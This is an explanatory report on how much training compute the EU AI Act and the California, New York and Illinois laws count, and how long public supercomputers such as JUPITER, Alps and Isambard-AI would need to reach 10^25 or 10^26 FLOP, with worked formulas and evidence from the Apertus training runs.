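# How long public AI supercomputers would need to reach 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

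## What do the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds count?

Both thresholds count the total additions and multiplications that computers perform to train one AI model, from the first large run through later fine-tuning. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the threshold in California, New York and Illinois laws is 10^26. Because these are total operations rather than operations per second, a slow machine can reach either threshold if it runs for long enough.

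An AI model acquires its abilities during training, when software feeds it a very large body of text or other data and, after each batch, slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Lawmakers wanted a simple test for which models deserve extra scrutiny, so they set thresholds for the amount of arithmetic in training, usually called training compute. Private companies do most of the largest training in data centres they own or rent, but governments also pay for supercomputers built from the same kinds of chips, including JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland, Isambard-AI in the United Kingdom and El Capitan in the United States. Whether and how soon a publicly funded supercomputer could produce a model above a threshold depends mostly on the number of operations required divided by the number the machine delivers per second.

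### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of floating-point operations per second, and differs from FLOP as kilometres per hour differ from kilometres. The laws set their thresholds in FLOP, while hardware vendors advertise FLOP/s.

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second) in the 16-bit number format common in training. One H100 running continuously at that speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations and 3,200 years for 10^26. Developers therefore train a model on thousands of accelerators at once. In a training run, a group of accelerators updates one model's parameters until they have processed the planned data,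 stopping for failures and then restarting.

Computing centres usually grant time in accelerator-hours. A thousand accelerators running for a day use 24,000 accelerator-hours. At peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations would take 2.8 million accelerator-hours. Real runs reach only a fraction of peak speed and need several times as many.

### From the size of a model to a number of operations

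Nobody has to watch the chips to estimate the total. For most language models a rule of thumb does it:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers this formula as one accepted method. The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak actually used.

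The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. In the forward pass, where the model computes its prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the software calculates how the error depends on the parameter, which determines the parameter's adjustment, and how the error depends on the incoming value, which it passes back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations.

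So a model with 111 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens lands almost exactly on the European line:

6 × (1.11 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

For the American line, take 463 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.63 × 10^11) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

The second data set is large but realistic. The European Commission's examples of the formula include two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that were each trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training them took only about 1.3 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, far below either threshold, largely because the models are so small.

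The rule has two weak spots. The first is that many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parameters. Only the active ones do arithmetic, and N should include only those. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, would use 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens and stay under the European line. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 9 × 10^25, twenty times too much. (The Commission's version of the formula does use total parameters, but the Commission offers it for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active.)

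The rule also omits the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In a standard design, attention adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d) to the total, where n is the number of tokens the model handles at once and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. With a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67% for texts of 131,072 tokens. The Commission's footnote on this point sets a condition that compares n with the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically every modern model meets that condition, so it doesn't help identify texts long enough to make the rule inaccurate. Developers usually do most of their training on shorter texts, and the rule of thumb is a good estimate for whole runs.

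### Which law uses which number

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

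The Act does not generally exempt public bodies. Its definition of a provider, quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that places a model on the Union market, whether for payment or free of charge, and whether from inside or outside the Union. A model that stays in the laboratory as research falls outside the definition. Open release gives little relief above 10^25 FLOP, because free and open-source models can be exempt from some of the Act's transparency duties only if they do not count as systemic-risk models. A consortium that trained an open model past 10^25 FLOP on a public supercomputer and put it on the European market would face much the same obligations as a company.

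The threshold in the United States is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

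The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does the Illinois law, SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The 10^26 figure is in the bill text, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figure for the Act as passed.

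Compute alone triggers only some of the duties in these state laws. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP must still publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. New York's act also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York research institutions, and accredited colleges and universities in the state insofar as they do academic research on AI models.

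The 10^26 threshold predates all of the state laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to tell the federal government about models above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared the order with the AI Act and estimated the cost of reaching each threshold. At $2 per H100-hour, with 50% added for bugs and failures, 10^25 FLOP came to about $10 million and 10^26 to about $104 million. Clark predicted that the AI Act's threshold would catch far more models than its drafters expected.

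The Commission can change the European threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new legislative round, and Article 51 requires such an act when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that by April the Commission had still not committed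 to a change. The threshold is still 10^25 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

California also has a review procedure. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If either threshold changes, the time needed to reach it changes in proportion, so a threshold three times as high takes three times as long on the same machine at the same speed.

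### What goes into the total

Article 51 counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage on general data, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards is work on the same model. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

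If a developer trains on synthetic data, meaning material that a model has written, and that data is not publicly accessible, it must count the computation used to generate the data, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100. The developer does not count the computation used to generate public synthetic data, because it may be unable to tell that data from anything else on the internet.

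Several other costs stay out of the sum:

- testing a finished model, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour;
- experiments that only teach the researchers something, such as failed trials of a new method;
- training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a bigger one's outputs;
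- repeating intermediate calculations to save memory.

The counting rules can produce odd results for distillation. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and then trains a small model on its outputs, the parent's 10^26 FLOP does not count toward the small model's total. If the outputs are private, though, the compute used to generate them does count, because it falls under the rule on synthetic data.

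The three state laws cover this much more briefly. Each counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. None mentions synthetic data. Answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning presumably count as part of that process, but it is less clear whether a data set that the developer generated beforehand counts.

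Precision makes no difference to the count. The Commission wants operations in all number formats counted equally, and the state laws include integer arithmetic. But an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training reaches a threshold in about half the time, if it can keep the chips equally busy. Clark assumed 8-bit training at 40% of peak speed and calculated that 10^25 FLOP would take 3.47 million chip-hours. The same calculation with 16-bit numbers gives 7 million.

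### Crossing the line after the main run

Suppose a university consortium trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the European threshold. The consortium then fine-tunes the model on another 0.5 trillion tokens. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes 4 trillion tokens of practice answers and the consortium trains it on the best quarter. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, so it takes 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training. These calculations follow the Commission's rules.

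| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6 × 10^11 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 trillion | 6 × 10^11 | 0.3 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Writing practice answers | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^11 | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Training on the best quarter | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^11 | 0.6 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 |

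The model crosses the threshold while generating answers, most of which the consortium will discard. It would still cross the threshold if the later stages ran on a different machine or a year later. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins, and those whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life. A consortium that had planned all four stages from the start should have notified the Commission before the first one.

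The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, which means it could be above the 10^25 threshold.

### How many models have passed each line

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and estimates their training compute. According to Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first of these models above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections count each new large training run once, however many fine-tuned versions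 come out of it.

The available count of models above 10^25 FLOP is second-hand. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), which labels its own evidence weak, relays a report that Epoch's database had more than 30 such models in May 2026. The true number is probably much higher by now, because Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months.

The 10^25 threshold no longer marks the frontier. It reflects the technology of 2023, when few developers could afford a run that large. The 10^26 threshold is also becoming dated. Grok-3 had already passed it by early 2025, and in Epoch's median scenario the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would make the largest run of late 2026 about fifteen times the size of the largest in early 2025. Leading companies passed 10^25 FLOP years ago, but a public machine that took a model to that level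 today would still bring its owners under the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models.

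## How is a supercomputer's advertised speed turned into training time?

Training time is the number of operations a model needs divided by the number the machine performs per second. The second number is hard to find because machines almost never train models at the speed that owners and vendors advertise. JUPITER's advertised speeds range from 1 to 90 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second), but a realistic speed for training is about 7 exaFLOP/s.

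### The formula

T = C / (n × P × U × A)

- T is the calendar time from start to finish, in seconds.
- C is the training compute in FLOP, here 10^25 or 10^26.
- n is the number of accelerators working on the run, which may be far fewer than the machine has.
- P is the peak speed of one accelerator in FLOP/s, in the number format used for training.
- U is model FLOP utilization (MFU), the operations per second that the model's training requires divided by the peak speed of the hardware.
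- A is availability, the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress.

Take 10,000 H100s with a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s each, an MFU of 30% and an availability of 90%:

T = 10^25 / (10^4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 3.7 × 10^6 seconds, or 43 days

The hardware-based method in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines uses nearly the same equation, C = N × L × H × U, where C is compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time they are in use, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is average utilization. A developer can use it to calculate the compute of a finished run, or rearrange it to estimate how long a planned run will take. Under the annex, if the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the machine mixes types of chip, H is the weighted average of their peak speeds.

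The Commission's formula has no term for availability, and it doesn't need one when compute is calculated after training. The developer can either leave idle hours out of L or include them and use a lower average U, and C comes out the same. A planner estimating training time in advance has to take care to count lost time only once. If U is calculated from the tokens processed over a whole calendar period, including stoppages, then A should be 1.

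The calculated training times are approximate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared hardware-based compute estimates for 23 models with estimates based on the models' parameters and training data. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. With an error of that size, a calculated 20 days could easily be 14 or 28.

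### Which utilization to use

MFU is the number of tokens the model processes per second, multiplied by 6 operations for each of its parameters and divided by the combined peak speed of the chips. At 30% MFU, 10,000 H100s training a model with 100 billion parameters would process about 4.9 million tokens per second.

The other 70% of the peak goes unused for several reasons. Erben and colleagues note that a chip can move data through its memory only so fast, and that some calculations have to wait for the results of others. Chips in a large run also wait for each other because they must exchange results over the network after every batch. Their study puts typical MFU for language models at 20% to 60%.

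Some developers report hardware FLOP utilization instead, which is higher because it includes repeated work. In the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate values that the backward pass needs. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so the software often discards them and calculates them again. In the extreme case, it repeats the whole forward pass, and the chips perform 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. A hardware utilization of 40% is then equivalent to an MFU of 30%.

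MFU is the right measure for the thresholds because the Commission's rules let developers leave the repeated work out of the total. Entering 40% hardware utilization as if it were MFU makes the calculated training time a quarter too short.

Monitoring software often reports another measure called "GPU utilization", the share of time in which a chip is doing any work. It can be near 100% while MFU is 30%. The Commission's annex uses the term "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure is meant, and its worked examples assume 50%. In one example, 370,000 hours on H100s give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the same hours would give about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

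Near a threshold, the choice of utilization figure could affect whether a developer notifies the Commission. For example, 5.6 million logged H100-hours amount to 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilization but only 6 × 10^24 at 30%. A developer should therefore measure its own MFU instead of copying the figure from the example.

### Lost time

When one accelerator fails, the whole run usually stops. It then restarts from the latest checkpoint, a copy of the model that the software saves regularly, and loses any work done since.

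More chips mean more failures. According to Erben and colleagues, a chip failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, whose largest version used 16,384 H100s, and a run on 100,000 chips would see a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. The failure rate per chip is nearly the same in both cases, and at that rate a run on 5,000 chips would stop about every ten hours.

Good preparation reduces the time lost to failures. In the Llama 3 training run, failures lowered utilization by an estimated 1%, or less than two minutes per failure. If each failure had wasted half an hour, availability would have dropped to 83%.

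Training runs on public machines also lose time to maintenance and job queues. A run that waits two days for every eight it computes has 80% availability and takes 25% longer. At 50% availability, the run takes twice as long.

### Why "AI exaflops" do not fit the formula

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A 64-bit number can hold about 16 significant decimal digits, while BF16, the 16-bit format common in training, holds two or three. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares this to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Many scientific simulations need the higher precision because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps, but AI training mostly works with the lower precision.

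Shorter numbers take less memory and simpler circuits, so chips handle them much faster. JUPITER and Isambard-AI both use the GH200, which combines a central processor and an H100 in one package. NVIDIA's datasheet lists its peak speeds as 67 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit, 990 in 16-bit (BF16) and 1,979 in 8-bit. The 990 is the same figure as the 989 usually given for the H100, rounded differently. The chip is almost 15 times faster in 16-bit than in 64-bit because much of it is circuitry designed to multiply blocks of short numbers.

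So an advertised speed means little until one knows the format, and the two most common kinds of headline figure use different formats.

The older kind comes from TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a test known as LINPACK. The speed is measured on the actual machine, but 64-bit arithmetic is the wrong kind for AI, so the ranking can badly mislead anyone interested in AI. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar LINPACK scores, 0.44 and 0.56 exaFLOP/s. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and as Pilz and colleagues point out, Eagle's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is nearly seven times Fugaku's.

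China's LineShine, the current TOP500 leader, has a LINPACK score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, more than twice JUPITER's. It first topped the list in June 2026 and kept its place in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It runs entirely on ordinary processors, without accelerators. On HPL-MxP, a related test that allows lower precision for much of the work, LineShine reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s, only 3.6 times its 64-bit score. TOP500 attributes the modest gain to the machine's design. HPL-MxP is closer to AI work than LINPACK is, but few owners run it, and it doesn't measure model training.

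Vendors calculate the newer kind of headline figure, "AI performance" or "AI exaflops", rather than measuring it. They multiply the peak speed on the chip's datasheet by the number of chips. They usually use the speed for the fastest number format the chip supports, which is 8-bit for the GH200 and 4-bit for some newer chips, and often double the result for sparsity.

Sparsity here means that if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Vendors count the skipped multiplications, which doubles the advertised speed. Developers don't normally train large models this way, since half of the parameters would have to be zero in that exact pattern. Skipped operations also shouldn't count toward a legal threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on nonzero parameters.

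The doubling from sparsity is easy to miss. In its datasheet for the H200, a close relative of the H100, NVIDIA (2023) lists a BF16 speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s and mentions sparsity only in a footnote. The formula should use the dense speed, which is half the listed figure and doesn't appear in the datasheet. If halving the number of bits always doubles the speed, a 4-bit speed with sparsity is eight times the dense BF16 speed.

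### JUPITER, step by step

Published figures for JUPITER's AI performance differ. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025), a press release from the EU supercomputing body that owns the machine, lists about 24,000 GH200s, 1 exaFLOP/s, and "up to 80 ExaFLOP/s AI performance" in 8-bit with sparsity. NVIDIA's *Now Live*, released on the same occasion, lists up to 90 exaFLOP/s of AI performance without naming a format. Eleven days later, *European Exascale Era* (Bode, 2025), a presentation from the centre that runs JUPITER, listed 40 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit. December slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025) list "over 40", and an earlier set from the same centre lists "over 70", also in 8-bit.

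These are all the same computer. The simplest way to make sense of the figures is to ignore them and start again from the chip:

| Kind of speed | Per superchip (teraFLOP/s) | 24,000 superchips (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured with LINPACK | 42 | 1.0 |
| 8-bit peak, with sparsity | 3,958 | 95 |
| 8-bit peak, dense | 1,979 | 47 |
| BF16 peak, dense | 989 | 24 |
| BF16 in training, at 30% MFU | 297 | 7.1 |

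JUPITER's peak of 95 exaFLOP/s is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Removing the sparsity doubling lowers it to 47 exaFLOP/s, and moving from 8-bit to BF16 lowers it to 24. At an MFU of 30%, JUPITER would train a model at 7.1 exaFLOP/s, which is about seven times its TOP500 score and about a thirteenth of the 90 exaFLOP/s in the vendor's announcement.

The table also explains most of the disagreement. The figures of 70, 80 and 90 exaFLOP/s must all include sparsity, because 24,000 of these chips cannot exceed 47 exaFLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic. The figure of 40 is the dense equivalent of the 80. Both are still 16% lower than the datasheet implies, and the announcements give no reason. A lower clock speed would explain the gap, and is possible because operators can limit a GH200's power to anything between 450 and 1,000 watts. The 64-bit figures are also consistent with a lower clock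 speed. TOP500 lists a theoretical peak for JUPITER that works out at about 51 teraFLOP/s per superchip, compared with 67 on the datasheet.

The missing 16% need not affect the training time estimate. MFU measures the model's progress against the datasheet peak, so a chip that runs slower than its datasheet has a lower MFU. But P must be the same peak that was used to measure U. An MFU measured against 989 teraFLOP/s gives the wrong answer when multiplied by a different peak.

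Confusing the kinds of speed can make an estimate badly wrong. Dividing 10^25 FLOP by JUPITER's 1 exaFLOP/s gives 116 days, and dividing by 90 exaFLOP/s gives 31 hours. At 7.1 exaFLOP/s, training would take about 16 days if one run could use the whole machine without interruption.

### Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops

McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), in *Isambard-AI*, the paper that describes the British machine's design, give its speed as over 21 exaFLOP/s "of 8-bit floating point performance for LLM training", from 5,448 GH200s. They don't mention sparsity. But 21 exaFLOP/s spread over 5,448 chips is about 3,850 teraFLOP/s per chip, nearly twice what a GH200 can do in dense 8-bit arithmetic, so the figure has to include the doubling. The conversion takes two lines:

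5,448 × 3,958 teraFLOP/s ≈ 21.6 exaFLOP/s (8-bit peak, with sparsity)

5,448 × 989 teraFLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 exaFLOP/s (BF16 in training)

Later publicity tends to omit the number format. NVIDIA advertises "21 exaflops of AI performance", and ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* gives the same figure alongside a LINPACK score of 216 petaFLOP/s, or 0.216 exaFLOP/s. Isambard-AI's training speed of 1.6 exaFLOP/s is about seven and a half times that score, close to the ratio for JUPITER. For machines built from GH200s, multiplying the TOP500 LINPACK score by seven therefore gives a quick estimate of training speed. This doesn't work for other chips, because the ratio between their 16-bit and 64-bit speeds is different.

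### The reference rate

The cost of a run in accelerator-hours follows from the same formula. One H100 at 30% MFU performs this many operations in an hour:

989 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP

Dividing the thresholds by that number gives about 9.4 million accelerator-hours for 10^25 FLOP and 94 million for 10^26. This is the reference rate. It is deliberately a little pessimistic, since 30% is in the lower half of the range that Erben and colleagues give, and a team of researchers on a shared machine may not match the engineering of a large company. A plausible range is 20% to 40%:

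| MFU | FLOP per accelerator-hour | Million hours for 10^25 | Million hours for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.71 × 10^18 | 14 | 140 |
| 30% | 1.07 × 10^18 | 9.4 | 94 |
| 40% | 1.42 × 10^18 | 7.0 | 70 |

These are productive hours. Failures and restarts use up additional accelerator-hours because the other chips stay reserved while the run recovers, whereas days in the queue only lengthen the calendar. If a tenth of the reserved hours are wasted, a project aiming for 10^25 FLOP needs a grant of about 10.4 million hours.

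The rate applies directly to H100s and GH200s. A simple way to convert another chip to H100-equivalents is to divide its dense BF16 peak by 989 teraFLOP/s, though other formulas exist and the EU's tender for AI gigafactories has its own index. Peak speed also doesn't account for software. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large training runs despite a higher theoretical speed, which corresponds to a higher P and a lower U in the formula.

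### Which term matters most

Doubling any term in the formula's denominator halves the training time, but some terms can realistically change more than others. The table gives the time in days at full availability.

| Accelerators | 10^25 at 20% MFU | 10^25 at 30% MFU | 10^25 at 40% MFU | 10^26 at 30% MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 585 | 390 | 293 | 3,900 |
| 5,000 | 117 | 78 | 59 | 780 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 39 | 29 | 390 |
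| 25,000 | 23 | 16 | 12 | 156 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 39 |

For 10^25 FLOP, training time halves across the three columns, from poor to good utilization, and falls by a factor of a hundred down the rows, as the number of accelerators increases. The number of accelerators affects training time far more than anything else, and on a public machine that number depends on how much of the system one project can get.

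Suppose a machine has 25,000 accelerators. A skilled team that reaches 40% MFU on a tenth of them needs 117 days for 10^25 FLOP. A less skilled team that reaches only 20% MFU but uses the whole machine needs 23 days. Doubling the utilization only makes up for having half as many accelerators, so the skilled team still takes about five times as long.

The other terms affect training time less. A run takes about a third longer if the machine is available 70% of the time instead of 95%. Training in 8-bit precision halves the time at best. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as long as reaching 10^25, but the developer cannot change the threshold.

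The formula also gives the number of accelerators needed to meet a deadline. According to Erben and colleagues, the largest training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely ever to take more than a year, so three months is a reasonable target. At the reference rate, and assuming no lost time, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 4,300 accelerators, and reaching 10^26 takes about 43,000. Over a full year, the numbers are about 1,070 and 10,700. A project with a few hundred accelerators cannot realistically reach even the lower threshold, however well it uses them.

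The table favors the largest machines because it holds utilization constant down each column. Chips spend more time exchanging results as more of them share a run, and on a machine with a weak network this can reduce MFU substantially. If moving from 2,500 accelerators to 25,000 cut MFU from 40% to 20%, the run would still finish five times faster, in 23 days instead of 117. But it would use 14 million accelerator-hours instead of 7 million, leaving 7 million fewer for the machine's other users.

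## What share of peak speed do real training runs reach?

On H100-class chips, long language-model runs on public supercomputers have reached about 20% to 33% of 16-bit peak speed while running. Smaller runs have reached up to 40%. The 30% in the reference rate is therefore realistic, but it leaves little margin for problems and doesn't include time lost to faults and restarts. In one well-documented campaign, these losses lowered the average to 17%.

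### The Apertus run on Alps

The best evidence comes from Apertus, a family of open language models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained on Alps, the centre's public machine. The larger of the first two models has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives a speed of 723 tokens per second per accelerator on 4,096 GH200s. The rule of thumb turns this into an MFU:

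6 × (70 × 10^9) × 723 ≈ 304 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 304 teraFLOP/s per accelerator

304 / 989 ≈ 31%

The engineers also ran a strong-scaling test, keeping the batch at 16.8 million tokens while increasing the number of accelerators from 32 to 4,096. Efficiency at 4,096 was about 80% relative to the smallest run, which implies that each accelerator handled about 900 tokens per second at 32, an MFU of 38%. That is seven points higher than the MFU at 4,096, and the difference was lost to coordinating the chips.

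For the whole run, the rule of thumb gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team's estimate is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher. More than half of the gap comes from attention, which adds about 4% because the model handled 4,096 tokens at a time and has a width of 8,192. By either estimate, Apertus 70B used about two-thirds of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

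Processing 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second per accelerator takes 5.8 million accelerator-hours. The team estimates that the main run took around 6 million, not counting time for loading the model, slow early running, failures and downtime.

To reach 10^25 FLOP, the same model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens, or 1.59 times the compute of the original run. This would have raised the total from 6 million accelerator-hours to 9.5 million, close to the 9.4 million expected at the reference rate. The team estimates that the original run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 accelerators, including overheads. At that pace, the same accelerators would take about 143 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and almost four years to reach 10^26.

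Availability is harder to establish, because the number of accelerators changed during the run. Processing all 15 trillion tokens on 4,096 accelerators at full speed would have taken 59 days, which is 65% of the 90-day estimate. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a set of slides by Schlag, one of the project's leaders, also gives 4,096 accelerators for three months. But *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the technical report, reports that the team doubled the number of nodes after 4.4 trillion tokens. If the run went from 2,048 accelerators to 4,096, the computing alone would have taken 76 days, and a run of three months would imply an availability of about 84%. Both calculations assume full speed from the first day, but the run started slower. The exact availability therefore can't be calculated from the published figures,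 but 65% to 85% is a sensible range for planning.

### What cost time

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong, very little of which had to do with the model.

Storage was a major cause of uneven speed. The training data, about 63 terabytes, sat on a file system shared with other research projects, and Apertus training slowed down whenever those projects were busy. The engineers moved the data to faster solid-state storage and sent checkpoints to ordinary disks, which handle a few very large files well. At the start of each job, thousands of processes also loaded a software package of about 20 gigabytes at once, which caused delays until the engineers spread the package over several storage servers.

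The network also had faults. Small control messages travelled in the default traffic class and got stuck when the network was congested. Mismatched versions of two communication libraries made restarts slow and unreliable. The training software also sent many small messages where fewer large ones would have worked, and the fixed delay on each message added up.

Other bugs were in the operating system and the graphics driver. A timing error in the Linux kernel frequently crashed nodes during long jobs. A fix had existed since 2022, but the newest kernel validated for Alps didn't contain it, so the engineers patched Nvidia's driver instead. A driver feature that automatically moved data into GPU memory flooded some processor cores with interrupts. Linux also kept copies of recently read files in GPU memory, so training jobs ran out of space.

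Many of these faults are rare on one node and nearly unavoidable on hundreds. During later work on reinforcement learning, Coles and colleagues found that two programs on the same node sometimes chose the same network port and crashed the job. The chance was about 0.6% at small scale and about 78% on 256 nodes, which is what probability theory predicts if every node carries the small risk independently:

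1 − (1 − 0.006)^256 ≈ 0.79

Something failed every few hours, so the team saved a checkpoint every 250 updates of the model. They chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula, which weighs the time spent saving against the work lost in a failure:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

With 16.8 million tokens per update and 4,096 accelerators, 250 updates took about 24 minutes. The run therefore lost an average of 12 minutes of work per failure, plus the time needed to restart.

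Some delays had causes other than computing problems. A storm interrupted the supply of lake water that cools Alps, and other projects, including preparations for a supercomputing prize, also needed the machine. Coles and colleagues conclude that schedules for such runs need to explicitly set aside time for unexpected problems.

### A second campaign on the same machine

The next run was no faster for the large model, even though the worst bugs had been fixed and the team was experienced. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the existing models further on text, images and audio. The 70-billion-parameter model ran on 2,048 accelerators, and over its three main stages the speed fell from 325 teraFLOP/s per accelerator to 257 and then 195, or from 33% of peak to 20%. Excluding attention, the shares would be about 30% and 18%. The number of operations per token was the same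 in all three stages, so heavier work per token can't explain the decline.

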